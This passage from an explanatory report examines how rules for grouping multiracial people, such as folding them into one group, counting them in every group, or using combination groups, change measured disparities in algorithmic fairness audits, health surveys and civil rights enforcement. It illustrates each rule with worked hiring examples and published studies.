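Folding therefore changes the group's rate by w(p_M − p_S), the multiracial share multiplied by the difference between the two rates. For the Black group in the example, w is 200 / 1,200, or one sixth, and the difference is 30 − 41 = −11 percentage points, so the rate falls by 1.8 points, from 41.0 to 39.2 percent. For the Asian group, w is 300 / 800 and the difference is 10 points, so the rate rises by 3.75 points. The White group is so large that adding all 500 multiracial applicants lowers its rate by less than 0.2 points.

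The formula works for other fairness metrics too, but w can change with the metric. A true positive rate covers only qualified people, so w is the multiracial share of the merged group's qualified members. If 400 of the 1,000 Black applicants and 120 of the 200 Black–White applicants were qualified, w would be 23 percent for the true positive rate, compared with 17 percent for the selection rate.

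Whether folding widens or narrows a gap depends on where the multiracial rate lies relative to the rates of the two component groups.

| Multiracial selection rate | Folded into the group with the lower rate | Folded into the group with the higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below both groups | Gap widens | Gap narrows, and may reverse |
| Between the two groups | Gap narrows | Gap narrows |
| Above both groups | Gap narrows, and may reverse | Gap widens |

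The middle row may be the most important for evaluators. If multiracial people have a rate between those of their component groups, folding them into either group makes the disparity look smaller than excluding them would. Counting them in both groups also narrows the gap, by moving both groups' rates closer together. An evaluator who switches from exclusion to one of these rules could report an improvement even though the algorithm's decisions had not changed.

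A gap can reverse only if the multiracial rate lies far enough outside the range between the two single-race rates. If the original gap is g and the evaluator folds multiracial people into the lower group, their rate must exceed p_S + g/w. In the hiring example, the gap between Black and White applicants is 9 points and w is one sixth, so g/w is 54 points. The Black group would overtake the White group only if the algorithm selected more than 95 percent of Black–White applicants. A reversal is therefore very unlikely here, but the required rate falls as w grows.

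In real datasets, w can be tiny or large. In the study of veterans' records, folding multiracial people into their smallest group raised the count of African American veterans from 310,288 to 314,006, so w was about 1 percent. It raised the count of American Indian and Alaska Native veterans from 7,173 to 11,093, so w was about 35 percent. If the multiracial rate were 10 points below the single-race rate in each case, folding would lower the African American rate by about 0.1 points and the American Indian and Alaska Native rate by about 3.5 points.

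Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people in Hawaii are a more extreme case. According to *Now That We Are Disaggregating Race and Ethnicity Data*, they make up 11 percent of the state's population counting only people who report a single race, and 27 percent counting everyone who identifies with the group, so multiracial people are about 59 percent of the merged group. With the same single-race rates as in the hiring example, 41 and 50 percent, a multiracial rate of just over 56 percent would reverse the gap. *Applying Distinct Approaches to Racial and Ethnic Classification*, a 2026 study of births in the US military, also found that the choice between exclusive and overlapping groups was especially important for American Indian, Alaska Native and Pacific Islander people.

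Health data suggests that all three rows of the table occur and that the middle one is the most common. Koyama, Onufrak and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to preventive care among US adults of multiple races*, analysed survey answers from 3.3 million adults eligible for diabetes screening. For most multiracial subgroups, the share facing a barrier to care fell between the shares in their component groups. But adults who were both White and American Indian or Alaska Native were more likely to worry about the cost of care (17.8 percent) than those who reported only American Indian or Alaska Native (15.7 percent) or only White (9.8 percent). Asian–White adults were less likely to be uninsured (5.2 percent) than Asian adults (6.9 percent) or White adults (8.1 percent).

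The formula gives a rough estimate of how folding would change the figures on cost. Among people who reported American Indian or Alaska Native, either alone or with White, about 36 percent reported both races. Folding them into the American Indian or Alaska Native group would raise its rate to about 16.4 percent and widen its gap with White adults from 5.9 points to roughly 6.6. Folding them into the much larger White group would narrow the gap by only about 0.1 points. These are approximations, because Koyama and colleagues adjusted their percentages for age, sex and survey year.

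An evaluator can also run the formula backwards to find the rate for a group that a published table does not show separately. If a report gives a 41 percent rate for people who are only Black, a 39.2 percent rate for everyone who marked Black, and the sizes of both groups, the evaluator can calculate that the rate for multiracial Black people is about 30 percent. Even without the group sizes, the evaluator can tell whether the missing rate is above or below the merged rate, because a merged rate always lies between the rates of its two parts. *Effects of Ethnic Classification on Substantive Findings in Adolescent Mental Health Outcomes* (Yao, Bullen and colleagues, 2022) reports that 22.7 percent of New Zealand adolescents who were only Māori had self-harmed, compared with 27.6 percent of all who reported Māori. The rate among those who also reported another ethnicity was therefore almost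 certainly above 27.6 percent, although the inference is slightly inexact because the rates were statistically adjusted.

### What an average over a mixed category hides

A single mixed category gives multiracial applicants a selection rate of 240 / 500, or 48 percent. Their impact ratio is 0.96, which almost any auditor would accept. With combination groups, Asian–White applicants have the highest selection rate and become the new benchmark, while Black–White applicants have a ratio of 0.50, the lowest of any group. The change of benchmark accounts for only part of this difference. If White applicants are the benchmark under both rules, the ratio is still 0.96 for the mixed category and 0.60 for Black–White applicants.

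The average looks good because two opposite disparities nearly cancel out. If the algorithm had selected multiracial applicants at the White rate of 50 percent, it would have chosen 100 Black–White and 150 Asian–White applicants. It chose 60 and 180. The mixed category's selection rate reflects only the net shortfall of 10 people, which combines a shortfall of 40 Black–White applicants with a surplus of 30 Asian–White applicants.

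The average also depends on how many people of each background apply. Suppose that 400 of the next year's 500 multiracial applicants are Black–White and 100 are Asian–White, and the algorithm selects each group at the same rate as before. The mixed category's rate falls to 36 percent, and its ratio to the White rate falls from 0.96 to 0.72. An auditor who saw only the mixed category would conclude that the algorithm had started to discriminate against multiracial people, although it had treated Black–White applicants just as badly the year before.

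Asthma rates in California are a real example of opposite outcomes under one label. *Asthma Prevalence in the Disaggregated Multiracial Population of California* (Lam-Hine, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) used nine years of survey data from 88,201 adults. Among non-Hispanic adults, 14.0 percent of multiracial people had asthma at the time of the survey, compared with 10.0 percent of White people. Black–White adults had a higher rate than White adults, at 18.9 percent, but Asian–White adults had a lower one, at 6.6 percent, so the overall multiracial rate does not mean that multiracial adults in general are at higher risk. The Black–White figure is based on 268 people and has a wide margin of error, from 12.1 to 28.2 percent. The Asian–White figure is more precise, and its whole range, from 4.4 to 9.6 percent, is below both the White and the overall multiracial rates.

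Lam-Hine and colleagues still had to merge combinations reported by fewer than 50 people. They moved those people into broader multiracial groups, giving priority to any American Indian, Alaska Native or Pacific Islander identity so that these populations would not disappear from the results. Some averaging is therefore hard to avoid, even in a study designed to reduce it.

Single-race categories can also hide differences. In the same survey, 5.8 percent of non-Hispanic Asian adults had asthma, but the rate was 11.3 percent among Filipino adults and 2.6 percent among Korean adults. Splitting only the mixed category therefore solves only part of the problem. Still, a mixed category has a particular weakness because it combines people with backgrounds in groups that the evaluation otherwise treats as different enough to compare.

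Many fairness tools merge groups even further. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* examined 26 widely cited papers that proposed fairness algorithms and found that 10 of the methods could handle only two groups. It also notes that AI Fairness 360, IBM's toolkit for testing and reducing bias, codes race as White and non-White for such methods. Grazioso, Naccarella and Gallese (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, argue that reducing data to two categories distorts the measured unfairness, and propose versions of the metrics for any number of groups. The hiring example supports their argument. If everyone who marked a race other than White counts as non-White, the algorithm selected 900 of 2,000 non-White applicants. That is a selection rate of 45 percent and an impact ratio of 0.90, so the algorithm passes the four-fifths rule even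 though it selected only 30 percent of Black–White applicants.

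## Choosing among the rules

Two placement rules can lead to opposite verdicts on the same decisions, so an evaluator needs to choose between them for a reason that does not depend on the result. Sometimes part of the choice is set by law. New York City's law on auditing hiring tools, for example, prescribes the categories. Elsewhere, scholars and officials disagree about whether to base the choice on the cause of the disparity or on the needs of civil rights enforcement. Legal scholars also dispute whether multiracial people face a distinct kind of discrimination, and there is a long-running political argument about whether a separate category for them harms the groups they would otherwise belong to.

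### Matching the rule to the cause of the disparity

Forthal argues that no single rule suits every study. Race does not itself make people ill, but people of different races face different amounts of discrimination, poverty and untreated illness. A researcher should therefore first name the mechanism they think produces the disparity, then use existing evidence and social theory to work out which part of a multiracial person's background matters most for that mechanism. The researcher then counts the person with the group whose risk is most likely to be similar to theirs.

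Any racial comparison assumes that people in the same group have similar risks and that people in different groups do not. A study that counts a Black–White person as Black assumes that their risk resembles that of other Black people, which may be true for one cause of illness and false for another. The paper suggests rules for five kinds of mechanism:

| Suspected mechanism | Suggested placement rule | Reason |
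|---|---|---|
| Racial discrimination | Counting in every group | People may face discrimination over any of their backgrounds |
| Unmet need for psychiatric treatment | Folding into the more advantaged group | Multiracial Americans get psychiatric treatment at rates similar to White Americans |
| Childhood adversity, trauma and life stress | Folding into the less advantaged group | These risks stem from historical and inherited trauma, which is more common in less advantaged groups |
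| Chronic illness | Counting in every group, plus a mixed group | Multiracial people share some risks with their component groups and have others of their own |
| Sense of belonging to a racial group | Single mixed category, including Hispanic people who marked two or more races | Multiracial people of many backgrounds report exclusion |

Forthal offers these pairings as starting points, and some come with conditions. Counting multiracial people in each of their groups suits studies of discrimination partly because most discrimination questionnaires leave out experiences specific to multiracial people, such as having others deny their identity. If a questionnaire does cover these experiences, Forthal recommends adding a mixed group or using combination groups. The choice of rule therefore depends on both what causes the outcome and how the study measures it.

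The rule for psychiatric treatment counts multiracial people as White because they get treatment at similar rates to White people, so a researcher who uses it to study access to treatment has assumed part of the answer. An average across all multiracial people may also be wrong for particular combinations. In Koyama and colleagues' survey of barriers to care, for example, adults who were both White and American Indian or Alaska Native worried about costs more than either component group did. To justify folding a multiracial group into a single-race group, a researcher would need evidence about that specific combination from data other than the data under study.

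### From health research to algorithms

Forthal writes only about health, so applying the argument to a hiring screen, a face matcher or a clinical risk score is an extrapolation. It has some support in machine-learning research. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, argues that evaluators should choose which version of race to use, such as self-identified or observed race, based on the form of discrimination they want to measure. Wang also suggests that counting multiracial people in two racial groups might be informative, whereas counting non-binary people as both men and women could be harmful.

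If a hiring screen was trained on the past decisions of recruiters who held signs of Black identity against applicants, such as a photograph or membership of a Black student society, it may have learned to mark down anyone whose application contains those signs. That is discrimination in Forthal's sense, so this case favours counting in every group. If the evaluator had data on observed race, it would be a better match than self-identified race, because the recruiters reacted to what they saw.

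How recruiters perceive a multiracial applicant's race depends on the applicant's racial combination. *Discrimination in the 21st Century* (Leslie and Masuoka, 2023) reviews experiments in which people sorted computer-blended faces by race. Participants needed a much smaller share of minority features to classify a Black–White face as minority than an Asian–White face. They were also more likely to see a racially ambiguous person as White in business clothes and as Black when dressed as a janitor. If recruiters behave similarly, counting Black–White applicants as Black matches recruiters' perceptions more closely than counting Asian–White applicants as Asian does.

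The same screen might instead mark applicants down for their postcode or school. The mechanism would then be inherited disadvantage, and Forthal's pairing for life stress would favour counting multiracial applicants in the less advantaged group. Income data casts doubt on that choice for Black–White applicants, because the median income of Black–White adults is closer to that of White adults than to that of Black adults. In Leslie and Masuoka's 2019 figures, the median for adults aged 25 and over was $25,000 for Black people, $32,600 for Black–White people and $36,700 for White people.

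A face matcher judges whether two photographs show the same person. One plausible cause of unequal error rates is too few faces of some kinds in the training data. The software receives only photographs, so skin tone or observed race is more closely related to that cause than self-identified race is. If only self-identified race is available, combination groups are the most cautious choice, because the evaluator has no reason to expect the error rate for Black–White faces to match that of either component group. Leslie and Masuoka report that people take longer to classify multiracial faces and remember them less well, but human memory is weak evidence about how software performs.

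The choice for a clinical risk score depends on how race affects it. The program that Obermeyer and colleagues audited used health costs as a stand-in for medical need, so unequal access to care distorted its scores. An evaluator of such a program would need to know how much access to care people of each racial combination have. If the formula includes race, the evaluator should first group patients by the race the clinic entered, because a Black–White patient entered as Black gets the adjustment for Black patients. A second comparison by self-identified race would show how the clinic's choice affected multiracial patients.

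### When the cause is unknown, or there are several

Evaluators often audit an algorithm because they do not know what causes a disparity, or whether there is one. Several causes may also operate together, as when a hiring screen penalises both names and postcodes. Forthal's method requires the evaluator to identify the primary mechanism, which works only if there is evidence that one dominates. Without that evidence, the evaluator's choice of mechanism can determine the result of the audit. In the earlier hiring example, folding multiracial applicants into the White group gave an impact ratio of 0.82 for Black applicants, which passes the four-fifths rule, while counting them in each of their groups gave 0.73, which fails it.

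Another option is to combine groups whose outcomes are similar in the data. Dietrich (2009), in *Classifying Applicants for Fair Lending Analyses*, developed such a method for the US agency that supervises national banks. The law against discrimination in lending lists what lenders may not consider but does not specify how to classify applicants, and regulators at the time used different rules. Dietrich split mortgage applications into the smallest groups the data allowed, compared their denial rates and treated groups with similar rates as candidates for merging.

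At one large lender, 37.1 percent of all applications that included a Hispanic person were denied. The rate was 39.4 percent for Hispanic people who applied alone and 38.4 percent for pairs of Hispanic applicants, but only about 22 percent when one applicant was Hispanic and the other was not. Dietrich argued that differences this large are a reason to analyse the groups separately, whether the cause is the applicants' characteristics or unequal treatment. A later step compares the groups after accounting for creditworthiness. The mixed applications here came from two people of different ethnicities, but the same method could show whether Black–White individuals resemble Black applicants, White applicants or neither.

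Merging groups with similar outcomes is a problem because the outcome under test then determines the groups. A small racial combination may have a denial rate similar to another group's by chance, and the merged group will then look more uniform than it is. Two lenders may also form different groups, which makes their results hard to compare. An evaluator can reduce the role of chance by forming the groups with one part of the data and measuring disparities in the rest, but that requires enough multiracial people in both parts.

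When nobody knows the cause, combination groups are the best place to start, because they do not assume that Black–White applicants resemble those in any other group. In the hiring example, the algorithm selected 30 percent of Black–White applicants, a lower rate than for Black or White applicants. An evaluator who had counted them as Black or as White would not have seen that lower rate.

### What civil rights enforcement requires

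Civil rights agencies must be able to tell whether an employer, school or lender is breaking the law, even as more people mark several races. In March 2000, with the census about to produce data on 63 racial categories, OMB issued guidance on how to group multiracial answers for enforcement. OMB wanted a simple method that counted nobody twice or as a fraction and did not choose arbitrarily between minority groups.

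People who marked White and one minority race counted in the minority group, so the White group contained only people who marked White alone. People who marked two or more minority races, with or without White, counted in the group the complaint concerned or, in tests for disparate impact, in each of their minority groups in turn. In the earlier example with 40 Black–Asian applicants, the algorithm failed the four-fifths rule whether they counted as Black or as Asian. OMB gave no instruction for cases where an algorithm passes with one grouping and fails with the other.

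The rule for White-and-minority answers, which counts Black–White applicants as Black, makes sense if employers treat everyone they regard as Black alike. An employer who turns away Black applicants is unlikely to check whether they also marked White, so the rule puts all the likely victims in one group. But if Black–White applicants fare better than other Black applicants, combining them can hide discrimination. Suppose an algorithm selects 50 percent of White applicants, 390 of 1,000 applicants who marked only Black, and 100 of 200 Black–White applicants. The impact ratio for those who marked only Black is 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule. When the two groups are combined, the algorithm has selected 490 of 1,200 Black applicants, or 40.8 percent, and the ratio rises to 0.82, which passes.

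Leslie and Masuoka described this guidance as current in 2023, but OMB withdrew it the following year without replacing it. In the withdrawal notice, OMB describes counting people in each of their groups as useful for capturing everyone who might face a given experience, such as discrimination. This advice concerns presenting statistics, but it agrees with Forthal's pairing for discrimination.

The "derived_race" column of US mortgage data still uses a version of the old rule, but it can label couples differently from people applying alone. Under its specification, *Derived Fields Categorization 2018 Onward* (2020), an application from one Black–White person is labelled Black, while an application from two Black–White people is labelled "Joint", even though both gave the same answers. This is because "Joint" covers any application in which one person reports a minority race and the co-applicant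 reports White, alone or with other races. An evaluator who wants these couples in the Black group has to rebuild the group from the original race columns.

### Whether multiracial people face discrimination of their own

Folding and counting in every group both treat bias against a multiracial person as bias against one of their component groups. In *Judicial Erasure of Mixed-Race Discrimination* (2010), the legal scholar Nancy Leong argues that this misses prejudices distinct from those directed at people whom others see as belonging to a single race. She accepts that someone who dislikes Asian people may dislike a part-Asian person for the same reasons. But people may also see a multiracial person as confused, as polluted, as trying to pass for something else, or as an opportunist who claims a group for its advantages.

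Leong objects that courts turn such cases into claims of discrimination against a single race, which prevents plaintiffs from winning on the basis of what happened to them and further entrenches the existing categories. Discrimination cases also often depend on showing that someone of another race was treated better, and it can be hard to say whom the plaintiff should be compared with. Leslie and Masuoka describe *Walker v. Colorado*, in which the plaintiff had Black, Native American, Jewish and Anglo ancestry. It was unclear whether he had to show worse treatment than a White colleague, a Black one or someone else, and the court dismissed the case on other grounds without fully exploring the issue.

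Under Leong's remedy, plaintiffs would have to show that they fared worse than people whom the discriminator regarded as racially different. This does not require a new category. Fernandes (2013) replied in *Antidiscrimination Law and the Multiracial Experience* that multiracial people would have an effective remedy only if the law recognised them as a separate protected group.

Tanya Hernández (2018), in *Judges and the Judging of Mixed-Race Racial Identity Discrimination Claims*, disputes the premise that judges cannot understand what multiracial plaintiffs experience. As Leslie and Masuoka summarise her research, the great majority of these cases concern bias against a plaintiff's minority background, which is almost always Black. Courts have decided many cases with Black plaintiffs, so a multiracial plaintiff who claims anti-Black discrimination has useful precedents. Hernández also found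 two successful claims of discrimination against someone for being multiracial. In one, *Moore v. Board of Education of Harford County*, a Black teacher had insulted and injured a Black–White student because of his background. She considers such cases rare but thinks existing law can address them.

She also worries about where demands for reform could lead. In Fordham Law News' *What Emerging Multiracial Plaintiff Cases Suggest About Employment Discrimination Law*, she warns that Supreme Court litigation has begun to link the growth of multiracial identity with the idea that civil rights policies are obsolete. The foreword to Leslie and Masuoka gives a later example. When the court struck down affirmative action in college admissions in 2023, two justices wrote that increasingly multicultural families had led to disputes over who really belongs to a racial group.

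The court record cannot settle this dispute because it is consistent with both views. If most bias against multiracial plaintiffs is bias against Black people, most of their claims will allege that. But if courts respond better to familiar claims, lawyers will frame their cases in familiar terms regardless of what happened, and some people will not sue at all. There are also very few cases.

Fairness evaluators can compare outcomes for whole racial combinations, which courts usually lack the evidence to do. If the disadvantage comes only from bias against Black people, Black–White applicants should do about as badly as other Black applicants, or somewhat better if the bias is weaker for them. If Leong is right, their rate should be below those of both component groups, as the 30 percent rate is in the hiring example. Such a rate would not prove her right, because Black–White applicants might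 differ in experience or qualifications, but it would give the evaluator a reason to investigate. Folding these applicants into the Black group would hide their 30 percent rate, because the group's overall rate would fall by less than two points.

Leong's focus on the discriminator also suggests asking what information about a person's background the software receives. Prejudice against someone for being multiracial depends on knowing or guessing that they are. A model could acquire this prejudice from interviewers' ratings, or from applications that mention a multiracial student group. It is less likely to arise in a model that receives only test scores and employment dates.

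### Who reports discrimination

The best survey evidence in this debate comes from Leslie and Masuoka, who analysed a 2015 Pew Research Center survey of multiracial Americans. The survey asked people which of five kinds of racial discrimination they had experienced in the past year. The table shows three of these kinds and the average number, out of all five, that each group reported.

| Group | Respondents | Unfairly stopped by police | Treated unfairly by an employer | Slurs or jokes | Average number of experiences |
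|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,122 | 1% | 3% | 8% | 0.22 |
| Black | 508 | 9% | 11% | 11% | 0.49 |
| Hispanic | 151 | 4% | 8% | 17% | 0.45 |
| Asian | 256 | 2% | 8% | 13% | 0.37 |
| Black–White | 187 | 12% | 8% | 17% | 0.59 |
| Black–Hispanic | 47 | 13% | 9% | 23% | 0.60 |
| American Indian–Black | 135 | 10% | 7% | 16% | 0.55 |
| Hispanic–White | 291 | 7% | 7% | 16% | 0.44 |
| American Indian–White | 790 | 3% | 4% | 11% | 0.30 |
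| Asian–White | 120 | 3% | 1% | 15% | 0.28 |

The three multiracial groups with a Black parent reported the most discrimination, which fits Hernández's view that anti-Black bias explains most of what multiracial plaintiffs experience. Leslie and Masuoka conclude that multiracial people often experience discrimination much as single-race minorities do. Their figures support this for Black–White and Hispanic–White people but not for Asian–White people, whose average of 0.28 is closer to the White average than to the Asian one. A single mixed category would combine groups whose reported discrimination differs by a factor of two.

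The figures also vary with the kind of discrimination. Black–White respondents reported more unfair police stops than Black respondents but less unfair treatment by employers. If both differences were real, counting Black–White people as Black would widen the measured gap with White people in policing and narrow it in employment. With only 187 Black–White respondents, differences of three points could easily be due to chance. The gap between Asian and Asian–White respondents on treatment by employers, 8 percent against 1 percent, is harder to attribute to chance.

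The survey cannot show how common the prejudices Leong describes are, because none of its five questions was about hostility towards people for being multiracial. Leslie and Masuoka review other studies that did look for such hostility and found that multiracial people face exclusion by members of their own racial groups, sometimes including relatives. The table also classifies people by their parents' races, so it includes some who would mark only one race on a job application.

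### The politics of a separate category

In the 1990s, civil rights organisations feared that a multiracial category would shrink the groups they represented, while conservative Republicans such as Newt Gingrich supported the campaign for one. According to Leslie and Masuoka, these Republicans thought a growing multiracial population would show that racial categories mattered less and that the country had less need of race-based policies.

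Scholars in critical mixed-race studies, a field that examines multiracial identity as part of a racial hierarchy, have also warned that a separate multiracial category can become a middle position where White people have the highest status and Black people the lowest. People who can claim it gain some distance from Blackness or Indigeneity, and those who cannot are left in a smaller group with less political influence.

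Moving multiracial people to a separate category would shrink some groups much more than others. In the 2019 census survey, which Leslie and Masuoka use for their population figures, 40.7 million non-Hispanic people marked only Black and 2.7 million marked Black and White. Counting the Black–White people separately would shrink the combined group by about 6 percent. For American Indian and Alaska Native people, the corresponding figures were 2.2 million and 1.4 million, so the combined group would shrink by about 39 percent.

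Forms that offer a separate "Multiracial" box do the most damage, because they never record which groups a person belongs to. Leslie and Masuoka found that North Carolina and Florida had added such a box to their voter registration forms. They argue that this probably led to a serious undercount of minority voters, which can affect how states draw electoral districts, and they call the option tantamount to a tool of discrimination. US universities let students mark several races, but they lose the same information later, when they report only a "two or more races" total to the federal government.

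The main reply is that folding overrides what people say about themselves. Parents in the multiracial movement objected to hypodescent because it denied their children an identity they had chosen, and Forthal notes that a multiracial person may identify mainly with one of their groups, with all of them or with none. Telling people what their race is can itself be a form of mistreatment. Leslie and Masuoka recount the case of a Black–White man whose boss interrogated him for marking White on his job application. An evaluator who recodes that answer as Black does something similar, though only in a dataset. But self-identification can vary by setting. In one study Leslie and Masuoka cite, more than half of the adolescents who identified as multiracial at home chose a single race when asked at school.

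These objections are easier to reconcile in an evaluation than on a form. If people could mark every race that applies, the evaluator can count them in every group they marked. Black–White people then stay in both the Black and White groups, which addresses the fear of shrinking groups and respects the answers people gave. Counting in every group also fits Forthal's pairing for discrimination. It does not show whether multiracial people fare worse than both of their component groups, so the evaluator also needs combination groups. For an audit of hiring or lending where the cause of any disparity is unknown, using both rules is easier to defend than folding or a single mixed category.

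Evaluations need a further comparison for American Indian and Alaska Native people, because so many of them are multiracial. Leslie and Masuoka write that people who are both White and American Indian tend to resemble White people in education and income, but in their own figures this group falls between White people and American Indians, slightly closer to American Indians. Among adults aged 25 and over, 15.8 percent of those who marked only American Indian or Alaska Native had a bachelor's degree, compared with 25.5 percent of those who also marked White and 36.9 percent of White people. The figure for the first two groups combined is about 20 percent. An evaluator who reported only the combined figure would count the whole Native population but understate the disadvantage of people who marked no other race.

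## What studies found when they changed the categories

Several research teams have each sorted the people in a dataset by race in different ways and compared the results. The studies that measured multiracial people directly are mostly from health research. The machine-learning experiments described below varied an "Other" category or broad groups such as "non-White", so their findings apply to multiracial people only by analogy.

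### Five methods in a New Zealand survey

The most detailed comparison is *Effects of Ethnic Classification on Substantive Findings in Adolescent Mental Health Outcomes*, in which Yao and colleagues analysed a national survey of 8,275 secondary school students in New Zealand. Students could report any number of ethnic groups, and 32 percent reported more than one of the country's broad groups. They could also name a main group or answer that they couldn't choose only one. The survey included enough multi-ethnic students to compare several rules for categorising them.

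The table shows how five methods defined the Māori group and its comparison group, and whether the two differed significantly in self-harm over the past year.

| Method | Māori group | Comparison group | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination groups | Students who reported only Māori | Students who reported only European | No |
| Main group | Students who chose Māori as their main group | Students who chose European | No |
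| Fixed priority order, with Māori first | Everyone who reported Māori | Students who reported only European | Yes |
| Counting in every group | Everyone who reported Māori | Everyone who did not | Yes |
| Counting in every group, with a fixed reference | Everyone who reported Māori | Students who reported only European | Yes |

A researcher using either of the first two methods could have reported no clear evidence of a disparity in self-harm, while any of the other three methods produced a disparity from the same students' answers. After adjustment for age, sex, neighbourhood deprivation and urban or rural residence, the self-harm rate was 22.0 percent among students who reported only European and 22.7 percent among those who reported only Māori, a gap of 0.7 points. Under the priority order, the Māori rate was 27.7 percent and the gap was 5.7 points.

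The change is so large because most Māori students in the survey were multi-ethnic. Only 288 reported Māori alone, while 967 reported Māori and European and at least 203 reported other combinations. An analysis that dropped multi-ethnic students would describe fewer than one in five of the students who reported being Māori. If they are instead merged with the Māori-only students, they make up at least 80 percent of the group and, by the folding formula given earlier, largely determine its rate.

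Their rates were also high. The next table gives adjusted rates for the main single groups and some of the combinations.

| Ethnic groups reported | Students | Self-harm | Suicide attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| European only | 3,907 | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Māori only | 288 | 22.7% | 4.4% |
| Pacific only | 538 | 21.9% | 5.7% |
| Asian only | 738 | 17.0% | 2.7% |
| Māori and European | 967 | 26.7% | 4.4% |
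| Pacific and European | 384 | 24.6% | 6.2% |
| Asian and European | 224 | 23.3% | 5.5% |
| Māori, Pacific and European | 125 | 35.1% | 7.8% |

Every combination in the table had a higher self-harm rate than any of its component groups. Most of these differences were not statistically significant on their own, but the pattern is consistent enough to matter when an analyst merges groups. For example, counting everyone who reported being European raised the European rate of suicide attempts from 2.4 to 3.6 percent.

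In Yao and colleagues' survey, multi-ethnic students often had worse mental health than students in either of their component groups, but they tended to live in neighbourhoods whose deprivation was between the levels for those groups. Yao and colleagues also review earlier studies from New Zealand and the United States, in which multi-ethnic people's physical health, income or education generally fell between those of their component groups. So an evaluator cannot assume that a categorisation rule that narrows the gap for one outcome will narrow it for another, even with the same people.

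Researchers disagree about why mental health differs. The most common explanation is that having several heritages creates inner conflict about identity. More recent scholars attribute the difference to a society that treats belonging to one race as normal and stigmatises people who belong to more than one. The New Zealand figures cannot show which explanation is right, because the analysis did not measure either cause.

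### How much of the change comes from the comparison group

The largest shift in the New Zealand study came from changing the comparison group, rather than from how multi-ethnic students were assigned to the Māori group. Yao and colleagues measured differences in suicide attempts with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of an event in one group by the odds in another. The ratio was 1.49 when they compared all students who reported Māori ethnicity with all who did not, and 2.31 when they compared the same Māori students with those who reported only European ethnicity. For Pacific students, the same change raised the ratio from 1.89 to 2.74.

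The figures are lower because "everyone who did not report Māori" includes Pacific students, whose rate of suicide attempts was also high. Including other disadvantaged people in the comparison group makes a disparity look smaller. Researchers who count people in every group they report, using a yes-or-no column for each race, can easily make this mistake because the obvious comparison for a "yes" is everyone with a "no".

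Using the same reference group for every comparison avoids the problem but leaves some people out. The comparison of Māori with European-only students, for example, excluded students who reported only Asian ethnicity. *Ethnicity classification systems for public health surveys*, a New Zealand study of HIV surveillance among men who have sex with men, compared three classification methods and used European-only men as the reference group for each, so differences between the results came from how each method defined the other groups.

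Changing the method shifted the rates within an ethnic group by up to 0.12 standardised units and the differences between groups by up to 0.25. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small, but Yao and colleagues argue that this convention concerns differences between groups of people, whereas here only the method had changed. Large disparities remained under all five methods. Māori and Pacific students, for example, always had significantly more suicide attempts than their comparison groups. The choice of method changed the conclusion mainly where the disparity was modest, as it was for self-harm.

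Earlier New Zealand studies, mostly of adults' physical health, had similar results. According to Yao and colleagues, changing how people were categorised usually moved a group's unadjusted rate by no more than about 5 points. The gap between people who reported only Māori and everyone who reported Māori was sometimes larger, at 6 points in a study of smoking and 10 in one of infectious disease among young children. After adjustment for deprivation and similar factors, the method mostly did not affect which differences were significant, but it could still change their size considerably.

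### HIV stigma and the Black–White gap

Facente, Lam-Hine and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Racial Categorization on Effect Estimates*, compared three ways of classifying men with HIV in San Francisco who reported more than one race. They fitted the same kind of regression with each classification and called the three models "multiracial", "othering" and "hypodescent". The outcome was how often the men experienced stigma because of HIV, on a four-point scale, and the models adjusted for factors such as age, housing, mental health and viral load.

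Under hypodescent, the estimated difference for Black men reversed direction. It also became more precise, as one would expect when a group gains members. But the hypodescent model hid the finding that multiracial men reported more stigma than men of a single race. An analyst who compared models only on the precision of the estimate for Black men might have preferred this one and missed the disparity.

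Forthal describes the study as one in which the classification determined whether researchers observed a Black–White disparity at all. That warning is fair, but a reversal of sign does not by itself show a large change, because a small change can reverse the sign of an estimate close to zero. The distribution of answers about stigma may make such reversals easy. In *Psychosocial Determinants of HIV Stigma among Men Who Have Sex with Men*, another analysis from San Francisco, 352 of 584 men said they had never experienced HIV stigma and only 14 said they often had. If the answers in the classification study were similarly skewed, moving a few men with high scores into or out of a small racial group could noticeably change its average.

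Forthal also cites evidence that how researchers handle multiracial people in their data can change the estimates for other racial groups. It comes from *A Comparison of Methods for Classifying and Modeling Respondents* (Klein, Elliott and colleagues, 2019), a study of patients' experiences of health care.

The race a person chooses for themselves may not be the most accurate category for measuring disparities. Medical Xpress' *Limitations of question about race can create inaccurate picture of health-care disparities* (2011) describes Rice University research on medical forms that use the best-single-race rule, asking patients which one race describes them best. Some multiracial adults chose a group whose health differed from their own, and counting them in that group obscured the poor health of groups such as American Indians.

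Some records also limit which placement rules a researcher can compare. *Information Loss in Harmonizing Granular Race and Ethnicity Data* converted detailed answers from 1,211 participants in a health study to the categories of the US federal standard. The conversion put 338 people under "more than one race". Of these, 216 had selected several categories, but 122 had selected only "mixed or multiracial", so their answers named no component groups. A researcher could only put those 122, more than a third of the total, in a mixed category or exclude them. The study did not measure disparities, but it shows that a comparison of placement rules may cover only part of the multiracial population.

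### Training categories and evaluation categories

Racial categories can be used both to train a model and to evaluate it. During training, a developer may give the model each person's race as an input, or use race to calculate a penalty for unfair predictions. During evaluation, an auditor sorts people by race to compare the finished model's results across groups. The categories can differ between the two stages. For example, a developer could train a model with one "Asian" group, and an auditor could check its results separately for Hmong and Japanese people.

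In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Angelina Wang, Vikram Ramaswamy and Olga Russakovsky used prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey for California to train an ordinary neural network and five algorithms designed to reduce unfairness. In one experiment, they gave the algorithms labels that put Asian and Pacific Islander people in one group, two groups, or more than ten groups such as Hmong and Cambodian. They then evaluated every version on the most detailed groups, measuring the largest difference in true positive rate between any two.

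The algorithms often did better when trained on different groups from the ones the evaluation would compare. On the task of predicting whether someone's journey to work takes more than 20 minutes, an algorithm trained with only two groups did best, reducing the largest difference to about 0.03. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky suggest two possible reasons. A model trained with very small groups may learn chance patterns among the few people in them, and pooling data may help groups that follow similar patterns.

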